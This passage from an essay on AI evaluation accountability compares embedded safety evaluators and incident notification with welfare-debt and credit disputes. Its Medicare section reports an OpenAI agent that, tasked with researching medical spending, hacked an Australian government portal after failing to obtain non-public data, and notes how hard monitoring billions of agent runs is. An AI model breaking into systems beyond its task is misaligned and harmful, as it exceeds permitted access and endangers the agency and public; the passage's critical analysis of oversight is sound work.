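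These evaluators have standing only because the companies granted it. Apollo and Transluce can report a refusal, but doing so does not get them the missing records. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. That committee is the closest thing to an appeal body here, although it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. However, it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and the details are not final. An evaluator in that position could fear losing future access if its report is harsh. That fear is part of K in the first section's rule.

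### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
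|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from one government health body, then hacks the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
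| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

Nobody at Services Australia knew about the breach for the first 83 days, so nobody there could ask for the agent's records, dispute OpenAI's account or repair the portal. The agency clearly had standing, and a government can afford an investigation, but neither helped without notice. Michigan's claimants were in a similar position, although the state agency had at least sent them fraud notices, to accounts they no longer opened.

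Part of the delay came from the difficulty of checking. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One person spending a minute on each of a billion runs would need more than 8,000 years of full-time work, so software has to choose which runs people examine. That helps to explain the first 54 days, but not why OpenAI then took another 29 days to send an email, or why it used a public tip-off address.

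OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. That may well be right, but the finding came from the company responsible for the breach, and the agency could not begin to compare it with its own evidence for nearly three months. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of its executives conceded to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

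Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, without the safeguards on its public products. Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models, so if its staff found a problem with one, they could tell the board committee but not the public. Embedded evaluators therefore cannot replace a duty to notify the people affected, with a deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident.

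### Where the comparison with welfare and credit fails

A welfare claimant usually knows something the agency does not. Deanna Amato knew which months she had worked, and Mr D knew he had won his appeal. Shavell's argument for relying on appeals depends on such knowledge. Someone overseeing a capable model may know less about the subject than the model does, so inviting objections will not by itself supply the missing facts.

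A false debt also has a victim with a reason to object, but a flawed safety test may harm nobody in particular for months. The stake, S, is then close to zero for everyone outside the company. A company or government could create a stake by paying outsiders for each error they find. In the example of the 1,000 reports, the payment would have to exceed 4,000 dollars for fully checking random reports to be worthwhile.

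Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the earlier cases, because details of how a company trains its models could help a competitor or a criminal, whereas showing Tom Baker his own credit file endangers nobody. That risk is a reason to let trusted outsiders, rather than the public, see the material, but it doesn't justify hiding an incident from the people it affected.

The evaluators have some advantages over claimants. They are experts, work in teams and can apply what they learn from one assessment to the next, while most people wrongly told they owe a debt have never disputed one. But claimants have legal rights, however weak, and can ask a tribunal to enforce them. The evaluators' rights come mainly from agreements that the companies negotiated and can decline to renew.

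The remedies also differ. An agency can refund a false debt with interest, but nobody can undo a break-in, and a company cannot recall a model once other people have copied it. Pausing collection protects a debtor during a dispute. The equivalent for a new AI model would be to delay its release until the evaluators had reported, and a right to publish their findings would not be enough to secure that delay.
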